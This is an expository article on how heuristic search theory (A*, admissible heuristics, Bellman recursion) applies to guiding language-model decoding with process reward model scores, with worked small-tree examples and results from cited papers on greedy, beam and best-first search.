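# What heuristic search theory says about guiding language model decoding with learned scores

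## Decoding as search through a tree of partial responses

A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding procedure picks one and appends it to the text. Guided decoding adds a second model, trained to score unfinished text, and uses its scores to decide which continuations to keep. Because the language model itself does not change, *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, classifies these methods under inference, separately from methods that retrain the model.

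Heuristic search, a much older field of computer science than guided decoding, studies how to find a good path through a space too large to examine in full, using an estimate of how promising each partial path is. Its best-known algorithm, A* (pronounced "A-star"), dates from 1968 and provably returns the best path if the estimate meets a certain condition. Guided decoding also searches a huge space using estimates for partial paths, so it is natural to ask how much of the theory carries over when those estimates are learned and can be wrong. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) points to evidence that a search guided by imperfect scores can discard partial solutions that could still have succeeded and spend its effort on dead ends.

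### The tree

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. Each node is a *prefix*, or partial response, and its children are the prefixes one *step* longer. A step can be a token, a block of tokens or a line of reasoning, and the language model that proposes steps is called the *base model*. The root is the bare prompt, and the leaves are the finished responses. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) treats mathematical reasoning as a tree of this kind. Each leaf has an *outcome reward* r(y), which measures how good the finished response y is. In that paper, the reward is 1 for a correct solution with valid reasoning and 0 otherwise. In other settings it may be any number, often the output of a model of human preferences.

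The tree is far too big to search exhaustively. With only two options at each of 100 steps, it has about 10^30 leaves. When a step is a whole line of reasoning, even a single node has too many children to list, so in practice "expanding" a prefix means sampling continuations from the base model. The search then covers only a random part of the tree, and good guidance cannot recover a continuation that was never sampled.

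Two different paths through the tree never lead to the same node, because each node is a prefix that contains the whole path to it. This makes the tree simpler in one respect than a road map, where two routes can meet in the same city and a route planner has to remember which was shorter. *Bidirectional Search for Longest Paths* (2026) likewise notes that duplicates cannot occur in graph problems where a state is an entire path.

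A proof in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small tree. The first step is either A or B. After A, the base model finishes the response in one of two ways, each with probability one half. One ending has a reward of 6 and the other has a reward of −6. After B, there is only one ending, and its reward is 4.

We can reasonably value a prefix p in two ways. Its *best-completion value*, best(p), is the highest outcome reward that any completion of p attains, so best(A) = 6 and best(B) = 4. Its *average-completion value*, avg(p), is the expected outcome reward when the base model completes p, so avg(A) = ½ × 6 + ½ × (−6) = 0 and avg(B) = 4. The best-completion value therefore ranks A above B, while the average-completion value ranks B above A. If the reward is always 1 or 0, best(p) equals 1 exactly when p is a *viable prefix*, meaning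 that some completion turns it into a correct response, and avg(p) is the probability that the base model completes p correctly by itself.

### Where the scores come from

Nobody can compute either value for a real prefix, so guided decoding uses a learned estimate, the *score* s(p). In most of the research discussed here, the score comes from a *process reward model* (PRM), a model trained to score the steps of an unfinished response. An outcome reward model scores only finished responses.

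Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built the first large PRM data set for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The paper's PRM predicts the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of those probabilities.

Human labels are expensive, so the usual substitute is the rollout, in which a model completes the prefix several times and the label depends on how often the answer is right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran eight completions per step and tried two kinds of label. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, which directly estimates the average-completion value. The hard label is 1 if any of the eight reaches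 it, which is closer to the best-completion value but can miss successes that eight tries don't find. If the completing model succeeds from some viable prefix one time in twenty, all eight tries fail with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%, and the prefix is labelled a mistake in the training data. Rollout labels also change with the model that writes the completions, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) stresses. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its step labels from a newer source, formal proof checking.

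Preference data are the other common source. Each example is a pair of texts and a judgment of which is better. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one family of training methods in which the pair can consist of partial solutions. Where text has no clear division into steps, as in general question answering, *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains on complete responses and then applies the model to partial ones. This is convenient but risky. Rashid and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, by largely the same group, showing that a model trained only on full responses can give arbitrary scores to partial ones.

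*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the name "PRM" is also used for two kinds of model, one that scores whether the latest step is correct and one that predicts whether the response will end well. Zhang and colleagues reserve the name for the first kind and call the second a value model. The two can disagree, since a correct step may start an approach that the base model cannot finish, and a faulty step is sometimes followed by the right answer. Cinquin and colleagues interpret the score in a third way, as the probability that the prefix is viable. The distinction is important for search because the classical conditions compare a node's score with what lies below it in the tree, whereas the correctness of the latest step concerns the part of the tree above the node.

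### Procedures for searching the tree

*Greedy guidance*, the simplest procedure, samples some candidate next steps, takes the highest-scoring one and never returns to the others.

*Beam search* keeps several prefixes of equal depth. In each round, it extends every prefix, scores all the extensions and keeps the top few. The number it keeps is the *beam width*. In one setting, Cinquin and colleagues used a width of 4 and sampled 6 extensions per prefix, so each round produced 24 candidates and discarded 20. With a width of 1, beam search is greedy guidance.

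*Best-first search* keeps every prefix it has generated but not yet expanded in a set called the *frontier*, and always expands the highest-ranked one, whatever its depth. If a promising prefix leads only to low-ranked continuations, the search can go back to an alternative from many steps earlier. The drawback is that the frontier keeps growing.

*Best-of-N* samples N complete responses independently and returns the one with the highest score. Some versions score only the finished text, and others combine the scores of individual steps by taking their product, minimum or average. In every version, the scores have no influence on what the base model writes, so best-of-N does not search inside the tree.

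A* is best-first search with a particular ranking. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced it for problems such as finding the shortest road route between two cities. For each node n it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the path so far and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come, the *heuristic*. In the road example g is the distance already driven and h is the airline distance to the destination. The algorithm takes the node with the smallest f from the frontier. If that node is a goal, it stops; otherwise it expands the node, computes f for the successors, adds them to the frontier and repeats. Hart and colleagues proved that the result is a cheapest path whenever h never exceeds the true remaining cost. Airline distance qualifies, since no road is shorter than the straight line.

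### From costs to rewards

Route planners minimise and decoders maximise, so the condition on h has to be turned round. Most of the literature is about costs, though Stern, Kiesel and colleagues, in *Max Is More than Min*, studied the opposite case. The translation takes one line: let the cost of a response be minus its reward. The true remaining cost from p is then −best(p) and the heuristic is −s(p), and the requirement −s(p) ≤ −best(p) becomes

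s(p) ≥ best(p) for every prefix p.

A heuristic for minimizing cost is *admissible* if it never overestimates the cost. Here the search maximizes reward instead, so it expands the node with the largest f, and an admissible score never underestimates the attainable reward. (The 1968 paper used the word for the algorithm, and later authors applied it to the heuristic.) In the small tree, an admissible score must give A at least 6 and B at least 4. The average-completion value is not admissible because it gives A zero.

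Admissibility alone is easy to achieve. *Bidirectional Search for Longest Paths* points out that, for the problem of finding the longest path in a graph, the size of the whole remaining graph is a trivial upper bound. The counterpart in decoding is to give every prefix the maximum possible reward, which is admissible but can't rank one prefix above another.

A second change comes from where the reward sits. On a road, cost accumulates with every kilometre. In decoding, the usual set-up pays nothing until the response is finished, so g(p) = 0 for every unfinished prefix. Hence

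f(p) = 0 + s(p) = s(p) for an unfinished prefix, and f(y) = r(y) for a finished response.

In route planning, g is known and grows along the path, so it can correct a misleading h. A route that is already 900 kilometres long looks bad however low the estimate for the rest. In decoding, f has no known part for an unfinished prefix, so A* chooses which prefix to expand by the learned score alone, and any error in that score passes into f in full. A decoder often cannot check the true reward of a finished response either, in which case it has to use s(y) at the leaves as well, and search can at best find the response with the highest learned score.

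A smaller problem is that steps with no reward violate Hart and colleagues' assumption that every arc has a cost of at least some fixed δ > 0. That assumption ensures that the search eventually stops extending an endless path, because the path's cost grows too high. Without it, response length has to be capped.

### What "the best response" can mean

So far, we have defined the best response as the one with the highest outcome reward. Practical systems often have a different objective, and the small tree shows how much this can change the answer. Suppose the base model picks A and B equally often.

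| Response | Base probability | Outcome reward | Log probability + 0.2 × reward | Share after reweighting, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 0.25 | 6 | −0.19 | 41% |
| A, bad ending | 0.25 | −6 | −2.59 | 4% |
| B | 0.50 | 4 | 0.11 | 55% |

If only reward counts, the winner is A with its good ending.

A decoder may also want text that the base model finds likely, partly because a reward model can overrate strange responses. The objective is then log π(y) + w·r(y), where π(y) is the probability of the response under the base model and w > 0 sets the weight of the reward. In the small tree, B is the better first step for any w below about 0.35, and the table shows the case w = 0.2. Rashid and colleagues use a rule of this form token by token: they add the log probability of the next token to a weighted score of the prefix it would create. Following that rule greedily, with best(p)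 as the score, leads to the wrong first step here. Both first steps have the same probability and A has the higher score, so the decoder chooses A. A's good ending is less probable than B's, but that difference enters the sum only after the choice is made.

A* handles the same case correctly because g, the log probability of the prefix, is no longer zero under this objective. The estimate of the rest, w·best(p), is admissible because the remaining log probabilities can only lower the total. At w = 0.2, f(A) is 0.51 and f(B) is 0.11, so A* expands A first and finds endings worth −0.19 and −2.59. B then has the highest f on the frontier, and its only ending keeps the value 0.11, so the search stops there.

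The remaining goal is to sample responses rather than find the highest-scoring one. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) want to draw each response with probability proportional to π(y)·exp(r(y)/T), the base model's distribution reweighted by reward. Lowering the temperature T moves this distribution further from the base model and towards high-reward responses. The distribution maximises expected reward minus T times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Its most probable response is the one that maximises the combined objective above, log π(y) + w·r(y), when w = 1/T. Rohatgi and colleagues prefer sampling to maximising partly because of experimental evidence that sampling copes better with imperfect scores.

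Sampling needs a different score for each prefix, the average of exp(r(y)/T) over the base model's completions. At T = 5, this average is 1.81 for A and 2.23 for B. Multiplying each average by the base probability of its step and normalising gives A a 45% chance of being picked, which matches its share in the table. With exact values, choosing each step this way produces a perfect sample. An optimistic score, which A* requires, distorts the sample. If the value of A's good ending, 3.32, replaces A's average, the sampler picks A 60% of the time.

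## When taking the highest-scored step finds the best response

Greedy guidance never backtracks, so one wrong choice near the start can prevent it from finding the best response. But it always finds the best response if the scores satisfy a simple condition at every prefix.

### The max condition

Suppose that an unfinished prefix always has the same score as its highest-scored child, and that a finished response has its outcome reward as its score:

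s(p) = max s(c) over the children c of p, if p is unfinished;

s(y) = r(y), if y is finished.

Substituting the first line into itself replaces the children with grandchildren, then with great-grandchildren, until only finished responses are left:

s(p) = max s(c) = max max s(c′) = … = max r(y) = best(p),

where y runs over all completions of p. Only one score satisfies both lines, and it is the best-completion value. Rashid and colleagues state the condition for single tokens and unroll it in the same way.

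Greedy guidance therefore finds a response with the highest reward. The root's score is best(root), the highest reward in the whole tree. The highest-scored child of any prefix has the same score as the prefix, so every prefix that greedy guidance selects also scores best(root). The last one is a finished response, whose score is its reward, so its reward is best(root). If several children tie for the top score, greedy guidance can select any of them.

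Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search succeeds at any width for the same reason. If the beam contains a prefix that scores best(root), one of that prefix's children has the same score. Nothing in the tree scores higher, so the search keeps that child or another that ties with it. A wider beam therefore doesn't improve the result when the scores are exact.

In the earlier tree with two options at each of 100 steps, greedy guidance needs only 200 scores. But the proof holds only if the search scores every child, and a decoder that samples its candidates may miss some. Suppose that at each step the base model has a 0.3 chance of proposing a continuation from which the best response is still reachable. The chance that six samples include no such continuation is 0.7^6, or about 12%. Even with perfect scores, a decoder that draws six samples per step keeps the best response reachable through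 ten steps only 29% of the time.

Both lines of the condition are necessary. Giving every prefix a score of 7 satisfies the first line but provides no guidance, and only the second line rules this out.

The condition also implies that the score can never rise along a response and must stay constant along the best one, which is easy to check on a real model. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a case that breaks this rule. A reward model built on the language model Qwen3-32B scored the answer "It is Rome" to a question about the capital of Italy. The score fell during the filler words and rose sharply once "Rome" appeared. A best-completion value would have included the possible ending "Rome" from the start. The paper tests its intermediate scores as conditional expectations, which can rise when a response continues better than expected.

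### The Bellman equation behind it

The max condition is a special case of the Bellman optimality equation, the basic equation of planning and reinforcement learning. For a process that moves from state x to state x′ when an agent takes action a, the equation is

Q(x, a) = R(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) max Q(x′, a′),

where the sum runs over possible next states and the maximum over next actions a′. Q(x, a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of each next state, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

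In decoding, the state is the prefix and the action is the next step. Appending a step to a prefix always gives the same longer prefix, so the sum has a single term. There is no reward before the end, so R disappears for unfinished text. With γ = 1, only the max condition remains, and Q(x, a) is the score of the longer prefix. Rashid and colleagues derive this reduction, and Rohatgi and colleagues likewise identify the best-completion value as the classical optimal value function.

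Greedy guidance could choose a worse response if rewards were discounted. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that is 40 steps away counts for 0.13, and a reward of 0.5 that is 10 steps away counts for 0.30, so greedy guidance would choose the shorter response with the lower reward.

### Only the order of siblings matters

The max condition fixes the score of every prefix in the tree, which is far more than greedy guidance needs, because greedy guidance only compares siblings along its path. It finds a best response if some best response y* has, at every step, a prefix that scores higher than each of its siblings. Apart from ties, this condition is also necessary. With two options at each of 100 steps, it constrains only 100 comparisons, and the scores in the rest of the tree can be anything.

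The tree below has two first steps, C and D, each followed by one of two endings. The last two columns give two learned scores, which the decoder also uses for finished responses.

| Prefix | Best-completion value | Miscalibrated score | Accurate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| C1 (finished) | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| C2 (finished) | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
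| D1 (finished) | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| D2 (finished) | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

The miscalibrated score is off by 0.64 on average, but greedy guidance still takes C, then C1, and reaches the best response. The accurate score is off by only 0.02 on average, but it wrongly ranks D above C, so greedy guidance takes D and ends with a reward of 0.8. The loss is small because small errors can only swap siblings of nearly equal value, though these losses can add up over a long response.

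The results are reversed with the other search procedures. Using the miscalibrated score, beam search of width 2 keeps C and D, and then D1 and D2 push out C1. Best-first search expands C, then expands D because it now has the highest score on the frontier, and stops at D1. With the accurate score, both procedures find C1. Both compare prefixes that are not siblings, so they need scores on a common scale. A score that is good enough to guide greedy search may therefore be inadequate for them.

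Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, prove the corresponding condition for best-first search. The search never expands a node off one best path if and only if the prefix on that path always outranks everything else on the frontier, including alternatives left over from much earlier steps. In the 100-step tree, this requires 5,050 comparisons instead of 100. If the condition is violated, best-first search can still return to the right path later, as it does with the accurate score above.

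If a heuristic's job is to put states in the right order, it makes sense to train it to rank them. Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016), in *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, found that planning heuristics trained this way solved more problems than those trained by ordinary regression, and Chrestien and colleagues found the same advantage in all eight of their test domains. Part of the explanation is that regression often uses only the states on a known solution. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) gives an example of a heuristic that fits every state on the optimal plan with zero error but still misleads the search, because training did not constrain its estimates for neighbouring states.

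Planning researchers have a similar condition for problems where any solution will do. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) use a "direct" heuristic, which must meet two requirements at every non-goal state that a search can reach from the start by moves that each improve the heuristic. Each of these states must have a further improving move, and no improving move may lead to a dead end. Hill climbing, which keeps moving to a better-scored neighbour, then has to reach a goal, because the heuristic improves at every move and there are finitely many states. An older version of the condition covered every solvable state, including those that hill climbing would never visit.

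Pereira and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write such heuristics as Python programs. Whenever a program failed on a training problem, they showed the model the state where it went wrong. The model took 3.4 attempts on average to write a program that passed the training problems, and the resulting heuristics stayed direct on nearly all the larger test problems. So a language model can produce a score that meets this kind of condition. But the condition is much easier to check in planning than in decoding, because a planner can list every possible move and recognise a goal with certainty.

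Even under the weaker conditions, a suitable score can be hard to find. Chrestien and colleagues note that computing a perfect ranking is as hard as solving the original problem, since following a perfect ranking leads directly to the solution.

In *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead make assumptions about the reward itself. They assume that unfinished text has a utility, and that adding the same token to two texts of equal length never widens the gap between their utilities. They also assume that replacing one token of the best response changes the utility at that point by no more than a small ε. From these assumptions, they conclude that greedy decoding is almost optimal.

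These assumptions are very strong, because they let each further token add at most ε to the gap between any response and the best one. Every response of length L therefore ends up within L·ε of the best, and it hardly matters which tokens the decoder picks. Shin and colleagues found on two data sets that the distance between texts tends to shrink as they share more closing tokens, but this is an average trend, and the theorem requires the condition to hold for every pair. The condition fails easily in mathematics. For example, two drafts that differ only in the value they give to x may look equally promising until both add "so the answer is 6", which may follow from only one of those values.

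### Why reward models for finished responses misjudge prefixes

Reward models that learn from preference pairs usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the rewards so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible.

*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model trained this way on finished responses alone can give a prefix any score. The proof writes the reward of a response as a sum of contributions from its tokens, and training determines only the sum. A four-token response with a reward of 3 could have contributions of 0, 0, 0 and 3, or of 5, −9, 4 and 3. The prefix scores would then be 0, 0, 0 and 3, or 5, −4, 0 and 3, with the same training loss. If every response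 follows the first pattern, the scores give the decoder no guidance until the last token.

In practice, a neural network trained on whole texts applies some of what it has learned to partial ones, so its scores for them are not arbitrary. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between a reward model's score for the first 100 tokens and its score for the finished response, though some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which raises the figure. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which used 50 prompts, the correlation between the partial response's score and the final reward rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third.

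These correlations don't establish the condition that greedy guidance requires. They relate a prefix to the one completion that happened to follow it, whereas the condition concerns the best completion. They also pool many different texts, and a score can separate good texts from bad ones while misordering two siblings that differ by one token. The correlation is weakest in the first block, where a wrong choice affects the most text.

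The 2024 paper also compares the reward model with human judgment. Two people picked the more promising summary from each of 40 pairs, some of them cut short. The reward model's scores matched their choices on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the pairs cut at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, which is about what guessing would give. These figures are rough because there were only about ten pairs per length.

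### When prefixes inherit the label of the full response

An obvious remedy is to train on prefixes as well. In the same 2024 paper, Rashid and colleagues cut both responses of each pair to the same length and assumed that the prefix of the preferred response is the better prefix. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the learned scores then satisfy

σ(s(p) − s(q)) = the share of comparisons that p's extensions win against q's extensions.

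This removes the arbitrariness, but the order can still be wrong, as Rashid and colleagues showed a year later in Theorem 1 of their 2025 paper. Their counterexample has four responses. The best one, y*, and two poor ones, y₂ and y₃, begin with the prefix p. A decent response, y₁, begins with p's sibling q. The data contain three comparisons, all of them correct:

| Full responses | Inherited label |
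|---|---|
| y* beats y₁ | p beats q |
| y₁ beats y₂ | q beats p |
| y₁ beats y₃ | q beats p |

The prefix p of the best response y* wins one comparison in three. Training therefore leads to σ(s(p) − s(q)) = 1/3, so s(p) − s(q) = ln(1/2), or about −0.69. Greedy guidance chooses q and can no longer reach y*. More data in the same proportions would not correct this error. If p had nine poor extensions in the data instead of two, it would win one comparison in ten, and the difference would be about −2.2.

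The flaw is that prefixes inherit their labels from comparisons of finished responses. Each comparison is evidence only about the two responses compared, but a prefix p can have many other extensions. The learned score depends on how often p's recorded extensions win, while the best-completion value depends only on p's best extension. Many prefixes have just one recorded extension, and if it is poor, the prefix looks poor however good its other extensions might be. Theorem 2 of the same paper shows a related fault in scores that average over the base model's continuations.

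Theorem 1 proves that the wrong order can occur, but not that it is common. In the 2024 experiments, training on prefixes helped with summarisation. Greedy decoding with the prefix-trained scores achieved an average reward of 2.06, measured by a separate reward model, against 1.57 for an existing greedy method that used a full-response reward model. Sampling from the prefix-trained scores raised the average to 2.36. On a dialogue task, the advantage of the sampling version over the older method was not statistically significant. Inherited labels therefore seem better than no training on prefixes, though they guarantee nothing about the best response. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) refines the approach by giving less weight to pairs of short prefixes, where a reference reward model is less confident. This reduces the effect of a misleading label early in the response, but the label still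 comes from one particular ending.

### Adding the base model's log probability

So far the goal has been the highest reward. If the goal is log π(y) + w·r(y) instead, every step adds its own log probability to the total, and the recursion becomes

V(p) = max [log π(a | p) + V(pa)] over next steps a, with V(y) = w·r(y) for a finished response,

where pa is the prefix p extended by a. Unrolling it as before shows that V(p) is the highest total that any completion can still add: the log probability of all the remaining steps plus the weighted reward. Greedy guidance finds the best response if it picks the step with the highest log π(a | p) + V(pa).

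Even with best(pa) as its score, the usual token-by-token rule leaves out the log probability of everything after the next step. This is why it picked A in the small tree. With w = 0.2 again, V(A) = ln(1/2) + 0.2 × 6 = 0.51, because A's good ending has a probability of one half, and V(B) = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, because B's only ending is certain. The two first steps are equally probable, so the correct rule picks B.

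The missing term can easily be larger than the reward. Suppose the best completions of two siblings are equally probable except that one has 20 extra tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. Their future log probabilities differ by about 10, and at w = 2 their rewards would have to differ by 5 to make up for that.

Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains*, study the case with no reward, where the aim is to find the most probable sequence. In one example, a process in state 1 stays there with probability p or moves to state 2 with probability 1 − p, and from state 2 it always returns to state 1. With p = 0.55, always taking the likelier step means staying in state 1, which has a probability of 0.0025 over ten steps. Alternating between the states has a probability of 0.018, about seven times as high, because each return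 to state 1 has probability 1.

The opposite mistake is to rank steps by V(pa) alone and ignore each step's log probability. Chrestien and colleagues describe the same mistake in planning, where best-first search guided only by the exact remaining cost can fail to return the lowest-cost path. This cannot happen when reward comes only at the end, because each step then has zero cost.

Li and Bertsekas estimate the future term by rollout. For each candidate step, they complete the sequence with the greedy rule and multiply the probabilities along the way. In the two-state example, this recovers the most probable sequence. They also give a three-state example in which the best sequence must take two unlikely steps before reaching a state it never leaves. There, rollout from the next step repeats the greedy choice, and finding the best sequence requires looking two steps ahead.

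## Scores that measure the average continuation

Greedy guidance always finds the best response if it follows the best-completion value, but most learned scores estimate the average-completion value. This is because finding the best completion of a prefix requires searching the whole tree below it, while a few completions from the base model give a fair estimate of the average. The soft rollout labels from the first section are such estimates. *FunPRM* (2026) describes the same labels for code generation, and *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists six papers that get their step labels from rollouts.

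A score can be trained to predict the average final reward using only one completion per prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues sample whole responses, label every prefix with its response's final reward R, and train the score s to minimise the squared error (s − R)². The mean of R minimises the expected squared error, so with enough data and a flexible enough model the score converges to avg(p). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for right-or-wrong labels, has the same minimiser. *KARL* (2026) uses cross-entropy to train a small value model on an agent's own rollouts. At each step, its search samples two candidates and keeps the one with the higher predicted chance of success, which is greedy guidance by an average.

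### A wrong first step with exact averages

Controlled Decoding, a 2024 method, does the same with graded rewards. It trains its score on the base model's completions, each rated by a reward model. Theorem 2 of Rashid and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that such a score can rank the prefix of the best response below a sibling, even with unlimited training. The proof is the small tree from the first section, where A averages 0 and B averages 4. Greedy guidance takes B and ends with a reward of 4, although A could have led to 6.

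The average score for A is the value A would have if guidance stopped there. Without guidance, the base model writes the bad ending half the time, but a guided decoder would score both endings and choose the good one. The average is therefore too low for any prefix whose good completions take further guidance to find.

Greedy guidance by exact averages still has a guarantee, though a weaker one. The average of a prefix is a weighted average of its children's averages, and so cannot exceed the largest of them:

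avg(p) = Σ π(a | p) · avg(pa) ≤ max avg(pa).

If the search scores every child, moving to the highest-scored one never lowers the average. The final reward is therefore at least avg(root), the base model's average reward without search. In the small tree, the search gets a reward of 4, while the base model averages 2.

For a right-or-wrong reward, this is as good as the guarantee for the best-completion value. If the base model has any chance of success, avg(root) is positive, so the final reward is positive and must be 1. Theorem 2 therefore requires graded rewards. *Learned* averages can still fail on right-or-wrong problems, especially hard ones. If one step has a success rate of 0.0001 and its sibling has a rate of 0, rollouts will rarely reveal the difference.

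### The soft value

Between the average and the best lies a family of values with a temperature T:

soft(p) = T · log E[exp(r(y)/T)],

where E averages over the base model's completions of p. This is the average of exp(r(y)/T) from the first section, converted back to the scale of the rewards. It is never below avg(p) and never above best(p).

| Temperature T | Soft value of A | Soft value of B | Greedy choice |
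|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0 (the average) | 4 | B |
| 20 | 0.89 | 4 | B |
| 5 | 2.97 | 4 | B |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4 | B |
| 2 | 4.62 | 4 | A |
| 1 | 5.31 | 4 | A |
| Near 0 | 6 (the best) | 4 | A |

At a high temperature, every exponent is small and the exponential is almost a straight line, which leaves the plain average. As T falls, the largest reward dominates the mean. *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the value never decreases on the way down and converges to the maximum. Rohatgi and colleagues give the matching recursion,

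soft(p) = T · log Σ π(a | p) · exp(soft(pa)/T),

which turns into the max condition as T approaches zero.

How low T has to be depends on how rare the best completions are. If the base model writes one of them with probability q, the mean is at least q · exp(best(p)/T), and so

best(p) − T · log(1/q) ≤ soft(p) ≤ best(p).

If the single best completion has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, log(1/q) is about 21, and this bound puts the soft value within 1 of the best only if T is below about 0.05. The gap is smaller when many completions earn the top reward, because q is their combined probability. Rare completions also make the soft value hard to estimate. If none of the sampled rollouts is a best completion, lowering T only moves the estimate towards the reward of the best rollout in the sample.

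Another way to move a score from the average continuation toward the best is to increase the number of attempts instead of lowering a temperature. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) defines the value of a prefix as the expected highest reward among N completions. This is the average reward when N = 1 and approaches the best reward as N grows. The two methods are closely related. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) applies the soft formula to the rewards of many sampled programs during training, and finds that with a suitable temperature it closely matches a mixture of "at least one of k attempts succeeds" objectives. *MaxCode* (2026) also trains a value function on a maximum, but takes it over the later rewards on a single search path, so other paths do not count.

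For right-or-wrong rewards, neither route changes the ranking of prefixes. The soft value becomes

soft(p) = T · log(1 + avg(p) · (exp(1/T) − 1)),

which rises whenever avg(p) rises. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − avg(p))^N, also rises with avg(p). With exact values, greedy guidance and beam search would make the same choices at any temperature above zero.

This helps to interpret an experiment in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trained PRMs on soft values computed from 16 completions per step, with T = 0.5 for one data set and T = 0.1 for the other. If one completion in 16 succeeds, the plain average label is 0.06, while the soft label is 0.17 at T = 0.5 and 0.72 at T = 0.1. When used to pick the best of N responses, these PRMs beat existing ones by about 1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,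 and by 2–3% on the harder MATH set. But exact soft values and exact averages would have picked the same responses, because each response was scored by its lowest-scoring step. The advantage over plain average labels must therefore come from how the rescaled labels affect training, not from a better target for the search.

### Where beam search fails with exact values

In the small tree, beam search of width 2 keeps both A and B, so it finds the ending worth 6. But Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples in which no practical width is enough, even though every score is exact.

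In both examples, a response is a string of H tokens, each 0 or 1, and the base model picks each token with equal probability. With H = 8, a response earns 1 if its first token and its last four tokens are all 0. If its first token is 1, it earns a consolation reward whatever follows. Any other response earns nothing. Example C.1 sets the consolation reward at 1/8 and scores each prefix by the average reward of its continuations. Example C.2 raises the consolation reward to 1/2 and scores prefixes by the soft value at T = 1/((H − 2) · ln 2), or about 0.24.

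| Prefix length | C.1 average, starts with 0 | C.1 average, starts with 1 | C.2 soft value, starts with 0 | C.2 soft value, starts with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.50 |

From length 5 onwards, the columns for a first token of 0 assume that every token from the fifth on is also 0. (For C.2, Rohatgi and colleagues put the mean exponentiated reward after a first 0 at what would be 4 for this length. Counting the completions with zero reward makes it 4.94, still well below the 8 after a first 1.)

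Tokens 2 to 4 have no effect on the reward, so the eight prefixes of length 4 that start with 1 are equally good. All of them outrank every prefix that starts with 0. By length 4, a beam of width 8 or less therefore contains only prefixes that start with 1, and the search ends with the consolation reward. The discarded prefixes would have taken the lead one step later in C.2 and two steps later in C.1. In C.1, a beam of width 9 keeps one prefix that starts with 0, but the search succeeds only if a tie at length 5 is broken in that prefix's favor.

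In general, beam search fails at every width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), which is about 560 trillion for H = 100. Best-first search also fails. In C.1, it extends a prefix that starts with 1 until it reaches a finished response worth 0.125, then stops because that response still outranks the unexpanded prefix 0.

A lower temperature would fix C.2, but the temperature needed falls as responses get longer. The soft value ranks starting with 0 above starting with 1 only when T is below about 0.185 for H = 8, and below about 0.014 for H = 100. At H = 100, only one in 2^50 completions of the prefix 0 earns the full reward, so nobody could estimate the soft value from rollouts.

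The examples are artificial, but in real problems too, one approach may reliably earn partial credit while another earns full credit if a difficult second half goes right. The reliable approach then has the higher average, and beam search can fill up with minor variations of it.

### What the average is right for

The same exact scores work well if the decoder samples in proportion to them. Let w(y) ≥ 0 be a weight on finished responses, and let W(p) be its average over the base model's completions of p. The goal is to draw each response with probability π(y) · w(y)/W(root), the base model's distribution reweighted by w. Adding up the probabilities of all responses that begin with p, and then dividing the total for pa by the total for p, gives

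P(p) = Σ π(y) · w(y)/W(root) = π(p) · W(p)/W(root),

P(a | p) = P(pa)/P(p) = π(a | p) · W(pa)/W(p).

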